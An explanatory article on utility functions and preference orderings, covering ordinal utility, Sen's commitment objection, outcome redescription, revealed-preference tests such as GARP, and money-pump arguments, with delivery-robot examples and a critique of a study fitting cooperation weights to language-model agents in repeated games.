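# Utility functions over outcomes and the preference orderings they represent

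## Outcomes, preferences and utility numbers

In economics, decision theory and game theory, a utility function assigns a real number to every possible outcome, with larger numbers for outcomes that an agent ranks higher. The agent can be a person, a firm, a computer program or a robot. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers and investors, and computer scientists use them to describe programs that share an environment and interfere with each other. On the view that is now standard, the agent's ranking comes first and the numbers only record it. The economists who introduced the numbers in the 1870s thought they measured a quantity.

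### Two agents and one set of outcomes

Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Multi-Agent Interactions*, lecture slides that accompany a textbook on multi-agent systems, begin with two agents, i and j, and a set Ω = {ω₁, ω₂, …} of outcomes. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in every respect an agent cares about. Both agents are self-interested, which means that each acts on its own preferences, whatever those are about. Each has its own utility function:

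uᵢ : Ω → ℝ  and  uⱼ : Ω → ℝ

The agents share the set Ω but not the numbers. Each function induces a ranking of the outcomes. For agent i and any two outcomes x and y:

- x ≽ᵢ y (weak preference: i ranks x at least as high as y) means uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y);
- x ≻ᵢ y (strict preference: i ranks x above y) means uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y);
- x ∼ᵢ y (indifference: i ranks them level) means uᵢ(x) = uᵢ(y).

Weak preference is enough to define strict preference and indifference without numbers. An agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold. Some economics textbooks translate x ≽ y as "x is at least as good as y". Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, objects that this sounds like a judgment about goodness, when x ≽ y means only that the agent either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

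In the slides' first example, each agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D), and agent i's utility is 4 for both outcomes in which it cooperates and 1 for both in which it defects. With i's action written first, Wooldridge and colleagues give its preferences as (C, C) ≽ (C, D) ≻ (D, C) ≽ (D, D). Agent i is indifferent between the first two outcomes because both have utility 4, so the weak relation ≽ holds in both directions. A newcomer can misread this sign as a mild preference. Outcomes that an agent ranks equally form an indifference class, and i has two such classes here, each with two outcomes.

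### The corridor example

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor with room for only one. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes loses no time and the one that yields loses 3 minutes. If both yield, they lose 1 minute each resolving the standoff. If both go, they jam and lose 10 minutes each. Assume for now that each robot ranks outcomes only by its own delay.

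| Outcome | Robot i | Robot j | Minutes i loses | Minutes j loses | uᵢ | uⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | goes | yields | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ω₂ | yields | yields | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ω₃ | yields | goes | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ω₄ | goes | goes | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Robot i's ranking is ω₁ ≻ ω₂ ≻ ω₃ ≻ ω₄, and robot j's is ω₃ ≻ ω₂ ≻ ω₁ ≻ ω₄. Each robot likes going alone best, then both yielding, then yielding alone, then both going. Their rankings of the outcomes still conflict, because ω₁, in which i goes alone, is best for i and third for j.

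Wooldridge notes in his slides for the same chapter, *Multiagent Interactions*, that four outcomes allow 24 strict rankings. If ties are possible, there are 75. Game theorists call the corridor ranking chicken, after the dare in which two drivers head for a crash and the first to swerve loses face.

The utilities in the last two columns are positions counted from the bottom. For robot i, the numbers 100, 7, 6.5 and −2 would rank the outcomes equally well, and so would its delay with a minus sign, giving 0, −1, −3 and −10. The step from 4 to 3 in the table corresponds to 1 minute of delay, and the step from 2 to 1 corresponds to 7 minutes. The size of the steps doesn't matter as long as the numbers only have to rank outcomes, but it does when a robot has to choose between risky prospects.

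### From numbers to an ordering, and back

A preference ordering is a weak preference relation ≽ that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Every ranking that comes from a utility function has both properties.

Let u be any function from Ω to the real numbers, and let x ≽ y mean u(x) ≥ u(y).

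*Completeness.* For any outcomes x and y, u(x) and u(y) are real numbers, so u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x). Hence x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

*Transitivity.* Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. Then u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), hence u(x) ≥ u(z), which is to say x ≽ z. ∎

The proof uses no facts about the agent. Even randomly chosen utilities would induce an ordering, because real numbers are ordered. So writing down a utility function for an agent assumes that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes and that its preferences contain no cycles. An agent that strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no utility function, since the numbers would have to satisfy u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x).

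It is harder to start from an agent's preferences and determine whether any numbers fit them. A utility function u represents a preference relation ≽ when, for all outcomes x and y, u(x) ≥ u(y) holds exactly when x ≽ y. This is stricter than requiring only that u be larger for the outcome the agent strictly prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) explains that numbers meeting the looser requirement may exist even if the agent cannot compare two of its outcomes. But those numbers will rank one of the two outcomes above the other or rank them equal, and the agent does neither, so they do not represent its preferences.

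As proved above, only complete and transitive preferences can be represented by a utility function. Hausman uses a picture to make it plausible that these two properties are also enough when the set of alternatives is finite. Jill writes her alternatives on lined paper, putting those she prefers on higher rows and those she is indifferent between on the same row. Completeness ensures that every alternative has a place on the page, and transitivity ensures that none has to appear on two rows. Each row is an indifference class, and any numbering of the rows that increases up the page is a utility function for Jill. Infinite sets can need a further condition.

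Whether a representation exists is a separate question from how many there are, and older texts can blur the two. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, the economists Hicks and Allen (1934) said that one cannot go from a scale of preferences back to a utility function. They meant that one cannot recover one particular function, because too many fit. Successive positions numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could equally well be numbered 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and no behaviour of the individual could distinguish the two series. Squaring preserves the order here because the numbers are positive, but squaring 0, −1, −3 and −10 would reverse robot i's ranking. Utility is called ordinal when only the order of the numbers has meaning.

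### Neither money nor pleasure

The definition of utility does not involve usefulness or satisfaction, which the word ordinarily suggests, or money, which textbook examples often use. Wooldridge and colleagues warn their students that utility is not money, only a way to encode preferences. An agent that cares only about its bank balance could use the balance as its utility function, though many other functions would also fit. An agent that would rather be poor and honest than rich and dishonest assigns the higher number to being poor and honest.

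The confusion of utility with pleasure is harder to correct, because it makes utility numbers seem to explain preferences, which they cannot do. Going alone has utility 4 for robot i because the robot ranks it first, so the number cannot be the reason for the ranking. For Hausman, utility indicates what an agent prefers and is never itself one of the things preferred, so a person who wants good health and a faster internet connection does not also want some utility. "Maximising utility" just means that the agent ranks no option it believes to be available above the one it chooses.

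Economists took several decades to reach this position. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras derived demand and exchange from the utility that each extra unit of a good brings, a quantity that Jevons admitted nobody could measure. In December 1898 Vilfredo Pareto told a friend that he had found a way round this difficulty. As Mornati (2020) recounts in *Vilfredo Pareto*, he proposed to ask a person which combinations of two goods were exactly the same to them, without asking why. Each set of equivalent combinations then received an arbitrary index number, larger for the sets the person preferred. But Moscati (2005), in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*, finds Pareto still appealing to decreasing marginal utility, a property that can vanish when one renumbers the same ranking. Hicks and Allen set out in 1934 to remove such remnants, and rebuilt the theory of demand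 on the rates at which a consumer would trade one good for another. Historians usually call this a move from cardinal to ordinal utility, but Moscati (2011) argues that "cardinal" does not fit Jevons, Walras and their contemporary Carl Menger. They thought of measurement as finding how many times a unit goes into a thing, as with length, which is a stronger notion than modern cardinal utility.

### Three readings of preference

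Once preference is the basic notion, it matters what a preference is, and there are three main accounts. The definitions and the proof above hold on any account, since they concern only the structure of the relation. But what counts as evidence that an agent has a preference ordering depends on the account.

On the mental reading, a preference is a state of mind, a ranking that combines with beliefs to cause choices. Hausman defends this view and adds that the preferences of economic theory are total, meaning that they take into account everything the agent considers relevant. In everyday speech, by contrast, people might say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. An economist would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay at home.

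On the choice reading, a preference is a pattern in what the agent chooses. Paul Samuelson proposed this definition in 1938 to free economics of unobservable mental states. A theorem supports it. Suppose an agent chooses from every set of options. Suppose also that if it ever picks x when y is available, it never picks y from a set containing both without also picking x. Then its choices determine a complete and transitive relation, and it always chooses the highest-ranked options available.

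Hausman raises two objections to the choice reading, and the corridor illustrates both. The first is that choices depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, and it does not follow that he prefers death to eloping with her. Similarly, a robot with a faulty sensor may go because it registers the other robot as yielding, and the resulting jam does not show that it ranks a jam above a 3-minute wait. The second objection is that agents have preferences between outcomes they can never choose between. When Darcy proposes to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, he cannot choose whether she accepts, yet nobody can analyse the proposal as a game without knowing how he ranks acceptance and refusal. Similarly, robot i chooses between ω₁ and ω₂ if j yields, and between ω₃ and ω₄ if j goes. It never faces a choice between the outcomes in the other four of the six possible pairs,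 though its column in the table ranks those too.

Defenders of the choice reading can answer that preference depends on how an agent would choose if it had the option. Hausman replies that hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than states of mind, and that predicting them still requires premises about belief. His reply seems right about how to define preference, but neither side disputes that choices are evidence of it.

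On the third reading, a preference is a modelling device, and an agent has whatever ranking the best theory of its behaviour attributes to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists hold that such preferences are real if explanation and prediction require them. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* describes a weaker, instrumentalist version, which requires only that people behave as if they were maximising a certain function and that the function predicts choices nobody has yet observed.

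The three readings differ on whether machines have preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who take the mental view distinguish humans, and perhaps higher animals, from machines, plants and institutions, which have no states of mind but may still behave in a way that fits a ranking. On that view the corridor robots have no preferences, strictly speaking. On the choice reading, the answer depends on the choices recorded in the log of their past encounters. On the modelling reading, it is enough that the table predicts what they do. Language models can also answer questions about what they prefer, and such an answer can be taken as a report on an inner state or as verbal behaviour. A model's stated ranking, the options it picks and the success of a utility function in predicting those picks are therefore different kinds of evidence, and a result about one need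 not apply to the others.

### The order of the steps

To represent two agents by utility functions, we first choose a set of outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything either agent cares about. We then check that each agent's preferences over those outcomes are complete and transitive. If they are, we can look for utility numbers that represent them, though these may not exist when the set of outcomes is infinite. If the agents face risk, we also need their preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), which can give meaning to the size of the gaps between utilities. We can then enter both agents' utilities in a game matrix, but we cannot tell from the matrix whether robot i's 4 is worth as much as robot j's 4. For an existing AI system, someone also has to test whether it has a preference ordering and measure the utilities.

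## Choosing the outcomes and what self-interest covers

### How much an outcome has to include

A modeller has to choose the set of outcomes Ω before asking how any agent ranks them. The corridor table has four outcomes, one for each combination of actions, but the two outcomes "robot i arrives on time" and "robot i arrives late" might seem to be enough. If i counts as on time when it loses no more than 1 minute, it is on time in ω₁, where it goes alone, and in ω₂, where both robots yield, and it is late in the other two.

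Outcomes that record only whether robot i arrives on time are enough if i cares only about its own punctuality. But if i also cares about j's delay, it is not indifferent between arriving on time when j loses 3 minutes and arriving on time when j loses 1. A utility function can't represent that preference if both cases are described as "i arrives on time", because it gives each outcome only one number.

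Even the four original outcomes can be too coarse. Suppose one of the robots is always carrying medicine, and a building rule lets that robot go first. ω₁ now covers both cases where i goes first because it has the medicine and cases where i breaks the rule and makes the medicine wait. The delays are 0 and 3 minutes either way. If i cares about who broke the rule, we must split each outcome by which robot has the medicine. Four outcomes become eight, and the number of possible strict rankings rises from 24 to 40,320.

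Outcomes need to be described in detail because preferences depend on circumstances. Hausman writes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that he has no preference between coffee and beer as such. He has one preference between them at 7 a.m. with cereal and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

Too much detail does less harm than too little, because a distinction that an agent doesn't care about only produces ties, though it does give the agent more outcomes to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a further problem that detail causes in Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, which requires an agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", the agent must also rank an option that leads to it when the weather is cold. More detailed outcomes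 create more of these impossible options.

### Self-interest without selfishness

Robot i can care about j's delay and still be self-interested, since it is still acting on its own preferences. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham say in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* that a self-interested agent need not want to harm others or care only about itself. Morris and Ripstein likewise write in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that interests always belong to a self, but "they need not be interest in oneself".

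*Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of course slides from the University of British Columbia, describes an agent called Alice who can go to a club, go to the cinema or stay at home. She likes Carol and hates Bob, and each of them may be at the club or the cinema. That makes four cases for each of Alice's three options, or twelve outcomes. Her utility for the club is 100 if neither is there, 150 if only Carol is, and 10 if only Bob is. Her utility for staying at home is 50 wherever Bob and Carol are.

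A simple way to write concern for another agent is

uᵢ = gᵢ + θgⱼ

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the material gains of i and j, such as money or time saved, and θ is the weight that i puts on j's gain. At θ = 0 the agent is selfish, at θ = 1 it counts both gains equally, and a negative θ means spite.

The weight can change what kind of game the two agents are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. The UBC slides give an example from internet traffic. Two users send data with software that is meant to slow down when the network is congested. Each can use a correct version or a defective one that never slows down. If both use the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both use the defective version, each has a delay of 3. If they differ, the user with the defective version has no delay and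 the other has a delay of 4. Counting each millisecond of delay as a gain of −1, we can calculate user i's utilities for different values of θ:

| i's version | j's version | i's delay | j's delay | uᵢ at θ = 0 | uᵢ at θ = ⅓ | uᵢ at θ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1⅓ | −1½ |
| defective | correct | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1⅓ | −2 |
| correct | defective | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
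| defective | defective | 3 | 3 | −3 | −4 | −4½ |

When i switches from the defective to the correct version, i's delay rises by 1 millisecond and j's falls by 3, whichever version j uses, so i's utility changes by 3θ − 1. If θ is below ⅓, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in utilities as well as in milliseconds. If θ is exactly ⅓, i is indifferent between the versions. If θ is above ⅓, i prefers the correct version whatever j does. When both users have weights above ⅓, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma in utilities, though each combination of versions still produces the same delays.

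Other prisoner's dilemmas have two thresholds. Suppose each player gains 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gains 5 while the other player gains nothing. Against a defector, i prefers to cooperate when 5θ is more than 1 + θ, so when θ is above ¼. Against a cooperator, it prefers to cooperate only when 3 + 3θ is more than 5, so when θ is above ⅔. If both players' weights lie between ¼ and ⅔, the game becomes chicken, because they rank the outcomes as the corridor robots do, with defecting in place of going.

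The formula adds delays in milliseconds, so it doesn't require comparing the two users' utilities. But it shows why a matrix of delays or amounts of money may not give the agents' utilities. Material gains are utilities only for an agent that ranks outcomes by its own gain. So if two people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played for money, neither has necessarily chosen against their own preferences.

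### Sen's objection from commitment

The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in the nineteenth century that "every agent is actuated only by self interest", and meant self-interest narrowly. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked this view of people, and his objection also applies to the broader notion of self-interest. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. People who try to stop torture act from sympathy if the thought of it makes them feel ill, and from commitment if they feel no worse for knowing about it but think it wrong and are ready to act.

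The weight θ is a reasonable model of sympathy, because j's loss directly lowers i's utility. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, observes that sympathy poses less of a problem for the orthodox theory of rational choice than commitment does. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen thinks a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, with the person's own welfare only one of them. If so, we cannot infer from someone's choice how well off it would make them. Economists can avoid this conclusion by defining a person's interests so that every choice serves them, but this makes selfishness true by definition, and Sen calls it definitional egoism.

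The standard reply is that utility only represents a ranking. If preferences are total, as Hausman holds, commitments help shape that ranking, as Bonnie's promise to babysit did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the character of an act can be a feature of its outcomes, so "I lied" can be part of every possible outcome of a lie. In the corridor example, a robot committed to the medicine rule ranks keeping the rule and losing 3 minutes above breaking it and losing none.

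This protects the utility function but concedes much of what Sen wanted. If a ranking can include commitments, satisfying it need not make the agent better off, so economists who treat satisfied preferences as a measure of welfare need a separate argument for doing so. Different motives can also produce the same ranking. If i always yields when j has the medicine, it may be following the rule or giving j's minutes extra weight on those trips. If the corridor were widened so that j would lose only a few seconds by waiting, a robot that weighs minutes might go first, while one that follows the rule would still yield.

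Absolute prohibitions are harder to include. Suppose an agent ranks every outcome in which it kills an innocent person below every outcome in which it doesn't. This ranking is clear as long as the agent knows what each act will lead to. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, very many acts carry some small chance of killing someone. If the agent gave the prohibition absolute priority under risk, these tiny chances would override everything else it cared about.

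### When redescription makes the theory empty

The reply to Sen depends on our freedom to include more in the outcomes, and that freedom causes its own problem. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from a later paper by Sen, in which a guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, politely takes the small one. The guest's preferences therefore seem to form a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

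The cycle disappears if the outcomes include what is left for the host. Taking the big apple and leaving an orange is then a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving a small one. Describing the outcomes this way seems more accurate, and few people would call the guest irrational.

Unfortunately, the same method works for every cycle. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) considers an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and splits A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The agent now ranks the first above B, B above C, and C above the second, with no cycle. Filipović applies the method to an investor called Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb has odd feelings about particular pairings and no reason to think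 they affect his returns. But his preferences become transitive once Fiat counts as one outcome when the alternative is Renault and another when the alternative is Volkswagen.

We could go further and label every option with the full list of alternatives and the time of the choice. No option would appear twice, so no two choices could conflict. Any behaviour would then satisfy transitivity, and we could not use past choices to predict the next one. Defenders of expected utility can apply the same method to the Allais choices, a well-known pattern of choices between gambles, by adding regret to the description of one of the outcomes.

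### Broome's answer

The philosopher John Broome thinks only some redescriptions are legitimate. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he proposed that we should count two outcomes as different if some difference between them could justify a preference, and as the same otherwise. He calls such a difference a justifier. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. If it really would be cowardly, Broome allows Maurice to treat staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have visited Rome, and his preferences are no longer cyclical. Herb has no comparable justification for counting Fiat as two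 outcomes.

The drawback is that rationality then requires more than consistency. On a view that goes back to David Hume, no preference is irrational in itself, only in combination with others. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that this position is unstable. He argues that for transitivity to constrain preferences at all, a follower of Hume must admit that rationality sometimes requires indifference between two outcomes, which makes some preferences irrational whatever else the agent prefers.

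In 1996, James Dreier tried to defend the Humean view by appealing to preferences between options that could never be offered as a choice. If Maurice's preferences are really transitive, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering, even though nobody can offer him that choice, so transitivity still constrains his preferences. Filipović objects that Herb can pass the same test, since he may well say that he prefers Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou instead replies to Broome that decision theory starts from a description assumed to contain everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory must determine whether the description is correct. This answers the objection to decision theory, but the separate theory still has to be supplied.

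Broome's answer is hardest to apply to cases that fall between Maurice's and Herb's. Filipović imagines a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having just refused to climb one. To know whether feeling silly justifies distinguishing two outcomes, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse, and that seems to depend on whether Maurice may rationally care about it. Filipović concludes that we should stop refining outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains.

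Broome seems right that consistency cannot settle which outcomes are the same. But a modeller who wants to predict choices rather than judge them can use a weaker rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of balancing how well a description fits an agent's preferences against how simple it is. We would then keep a distinction only if it also helped to explain choices other than the one that prompted it. Maurice's fear of cowardice should affect how he responds to other dares, whereas Herb's dislike of Fiat beside Volkswagen explains only that one choice. We can't use this rule to decide whether Maurice is rational, which was Broome's question, but it prevents us from explaining every new choice with a new label.

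### Language models and the weight on others' gains

Researchers can also estimate θ from what agents do. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) did this for agents running on Google's Gemini Pro, a large language model (LLM), in two repeated games. Each agent ran in its own session and could not see the others' prompts or reasoning. A coordinator collected all the moves in a round before reporting the results.

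In the resource-allocation game, agents bid for a fixed resource, which is divided in proportion to their bids, and each agent pays what it bid. With two agents who each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 and gain 0.5 at equilibrium, where neither can gain more by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still split the resource equally, but each gains 0.9. In the Cournot game, a standard model of competition over quantities, each agent chooses a quantity x and gains bx minus x times the total quantity. With two agents and b = 15, each chooses 5 at equilibrium and gains 25. Their total gain is highest when each chooses 3.75 and gains about 28.

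The prompts made a large difference. When agents were told to maximise their gain in the current round only, play converged to the equilibrium. When they were told to maximise their total over all rounds, they changed their actions very slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. In a third prompt, agents were advised to cooperate because, if they all lowered their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and their costs would fall. They were given the goal of reaching "a low-bid cooperation state" and advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Two agents given this prompt moved close to the best joint result. Yao and colleagues print the cooperative prompt only for the resource game, so it is unclear how strongly they steered the agents in the Cournot game.

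They then fitted a utility function to the agents' moves. It has the form used above, own gain plus θ times the other's gain, with an added term, weighted by γ, that penalises an agent for acting differently from the other. In a Cournot game with b = 15, both agents began at a quantity of 5, which gives θ = 0. In round 2 the first agent cut its quantity to 4, which gives θ = 0.4, and by round 5 both were at 3.75, which gives θ = 1. The fitted θ fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in the last round.

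These numbers are less informative than they look. Each move supplies only one equation for two unknown weights, so the value of 0.4 in round 2 depends on assuming that γ = 0; with γ = 1, the same move gives θ = 0.6. When the experimenters made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other responded with 5, which Yao and colleagues fit with θ = 0 and γ = 1. A θ of about −0.11 with γ = 0, which would mean mild spite, fits that response equally well. From round 3 to round 5, the first agent kept its quantity at 3.75, but its fitted θ rose from 0.5 to 0.875 and then to 1, entirely because the other agent cut its own quantity.

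The experiment shows that someone who took the gains in the prompt as the agents' utilities, and assumed equilibrium play in every round, would often predict the wrong moves. It gives much weaker evidence that the model cares about other agents. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own gain, and one prompt explained how cooperation would help. In reasoning that Yao and colleagues quote, an agent decides to keep its bid low after noting that its profit has risen from 0.50 to 0.566. An agent that valued the other's gain in itself would also have reason to keep cooperating in the last round, when it has nothing more to gain by cooperating. The fitted weight of 0 in that round is what we would expect from a selfish agent that had cooperated only to get cooperation in return.

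Yao and colleagues think that a notion of fairness is built into these agents. Their evidence is that agents who could see only the total of everyone's actions behaved erratically, although the total is all they need to calculate their gains. But an agent that sees only the total cannot tell who is cooperating, and so cannot tell whom to reward or punish. A selfish agent would face the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues also say that the results depend on the prompt, the context and the model. To find out what the model itself prefers, a tester would at least have to leave the objective out of the prompt and include choices in which helping the other agent brings no later reward.

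## Checking that the preferences form an ordering

After choosing the outcomes, a modeller checks whether the agent's preferences over them are complete and transitive. A finite record of choices can show that preferences are not transitive. Incompleteness is harder to detect, because an agent that has to choose will pick something whether or not it ranks the options.

### Counting cycles in pairwise choices

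With n outcomes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 pairs for four outcomes and 45 for ten. Suppose a tester offers each pair once, the agent has to pick one outcome from it, and every pick expresses a strict preference. The picks then form an ordering unless they contain a cycle, and we only need to look for cycles of three, because any longer cycle implies one. Take a longer cycle that begins x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃ and returns to x₁. If the agent picked x₃ over x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle. If it picked x₁ over x₃, we can leave out x₂ and still have a cycle, one step shorter. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

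We can count these cyclic triples without inspecting them one by one. Let s be the number of pairs in which an outcome wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one outcome beats the other two. In a cyclic triple, each outcome wins once. An outcome with s wins beats both others in C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2 triples, so adding up these numbers gives the triples without a cycle. There are C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples altogether, and therefore

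number of cyclic triples = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s, 2)

Suppose a tester has robot i's planning software choose between the outcomes in each of the six pairs of corridor outcomes. If its choices follow the ranking ω₁ ≻ ω₂ ≻ ω₃ ≻ ω₄, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the formula gives 4 − (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0 cycles. Now suppose the software picks ω₄ (the jam) over ω₁ (going alone) and the other five picks stay the same. The win counts become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2 cycles, which are ω₁ ≻ ω₂ ≻ ω₄ ≻ ω₁ and ω₁ ≻ ω₃ ≻ ω₄ ≻ ω₁.

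A single odd answer produced both cycles, the most that four outcomes can have. But if the software had instead reversed two neighbours, such as ω₁ and ω₂, there would be no cycle, because the answers would fit a different ranking. The number of cycles therefore depends on which answers are wrong as well as how many.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of consistent preferences when there are few outcomes. With four outcomes, 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers are rankings, so an agent that picks at random has a 37.5% chance of producing no cycles. With ten outcomes, the chance is about 1 in 10 million. If the tester allows ties or skips some pairs, the formula no longer applies, because a longer cycle need not contain a cycle of three.

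### Choices from arbitrary menus

Records of ordinary behaviour rarely consist of choices between two outcomes. An agent chooses from whatever menu it faces, and ten outcomes can make 1,023 different menus. The theorem behind the choice reading of preference assumed that we observe a choice from every menu. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) show why this assumption matters. Suppose an agent picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, and we observe nothing else. The usual consistency conditions compare the choice from a menu with the choice from a smaller menu inside it. None of these menus is inside another, so the choices satisfy the conditions even though they form a cycle.

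The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) covers such cases. It uses three definitions:

- x is directly revealed preferred to y if the agent chose x from a menu that included y;
- x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct steps leads from x to y;
- x is strictly revealed preferred to y if, from some menu that included both, the agent chose x and did not choose y.

GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then y is not strictly revealed preferred to x. For example, suppose an agent picks a from {a, b, c}, c from {c, d} and d from {a, d}. No two of these menus share more than one option, so no two choices conflict. But a is revealed preferred to d through c, and d is strictly revealed preferred to a, so the three choices together violate GARP.

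An agent's choices from any collection of menus satisfy GARP exactly when some complete and transitive relation fits them, meaning that the agent always chooses the highest-ranked options on the menu. If the set of outcomes is finite, a utility function then fits them too. However, several orderings often fit the same choices, and these orderings can include comparisons that the agent never made. An agent can therefore satisfy GARP without having complete preferences.

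GARP also assumes that we see every option the agent would have been content to choose, but in practice we see only the one it took. An agent that is indifferent between a red and a blue screwdriver may take the red one today and the blue one tomorrow, which looks like a violation. If we allow for this by treating any pick as a possible tie, no behaviour can violate GARP, because an agent that is indifferent between all the options could make any choices. A choice may also fail to reveal a preference because the agent overlooked some options, as when a customer in a large wine shop never looks at the bottle they would have liked best.

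Spending data can avoid the problem with ties. Suppose that near any bundle of goods there is another that the consumer would like more. A consumer who buys one bundle when another was strictly cheaper must then strictly prefer the one they bought, since otherwise they could have afforded a bundle near the cheaper one that they liked more than their purchase. Afriat's theorem states that, with strict preference defined this way, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a utility function fits it. The corridor outcomes have no prices, so a tester has to either assume there are no ties or offer the same menu repeatedly and risk mistaking errors for indifference.

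### How a careful agent can have a cycle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, cites an example that Kenneth May published in 1954. An agent judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option is better on at least two. Suppose a delivery robot uses this rule to choose a route:

| | Speed | Battery use | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | best | second | worst |
| Route B | second | worst | best |
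| Route C | worst | best | second |

Suppose a robot prefers whichever of two routes is better on more criteria. Route A beats B on speed and battery use, B beats C on speed and noise, and C beats A on battery use and noise. The robot ranks the routes consistently on each criterion and applies its rule correctly, but its preferences form a cycle. The rule ignores how much better one route is than another. If the robot instead scored each route on each criterion and added up the scores, it could not produce a cycle, because the total would be a utility function. Three people who vote on the routes can produce the same cycle, so a committee or a firm can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does.

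Limited perception causes a different failure. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described a person who cannot taste small differences in how much sugar is in coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version with 1,000 cups, from C₀ with no sugar to C₉₉₉ with 999 grains. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one grain, so C₀ ∼ C₁, C₁ ∼ C₂ and so on up to C₉₉₉, but they prefer C₀ to C₉₉₉. A utility function would have to give every cup the same number and give C₀ a higher number than C₉₉₉.

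There is no cycle of strict preferences here, since the drinker only ever prefers a cup with less sugar. If the smallest difference they can taste is 100 grains, we can describe their preferences numerically by saying that they prefer one cup to another when it has at least 100 fewer grains. But the number of grains isn't a utility function, because the drinker has no preference between cups that differ by 99 grains.

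Imperceptible steps can also lead to a strict cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up causes a negligible increase in pain and earns $10,000. The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but at the highest settings would gladly give up the fortune, which could reach $10 million, to return to 0.

### The money pump

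The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that others can exploit people who have them. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955. A university offers a job candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because of the prestige, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay between those two is larger. In Gustafsson's retelling, the dean takes bribes. Let A⁻ be contract A minus a bribe so small that the candidate still prefers A⁻ to B.

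1. The candidate starts with A. The dean offers C in exchange, and the candidate accepts because C ≻ A.
2. The dean offers B in exchange for C, and the candidate accepts because B ≻ C.
3. The dean offers A in exchange for B, at the price of the bribe. The candidate accepts because A⁻ ≻ B.

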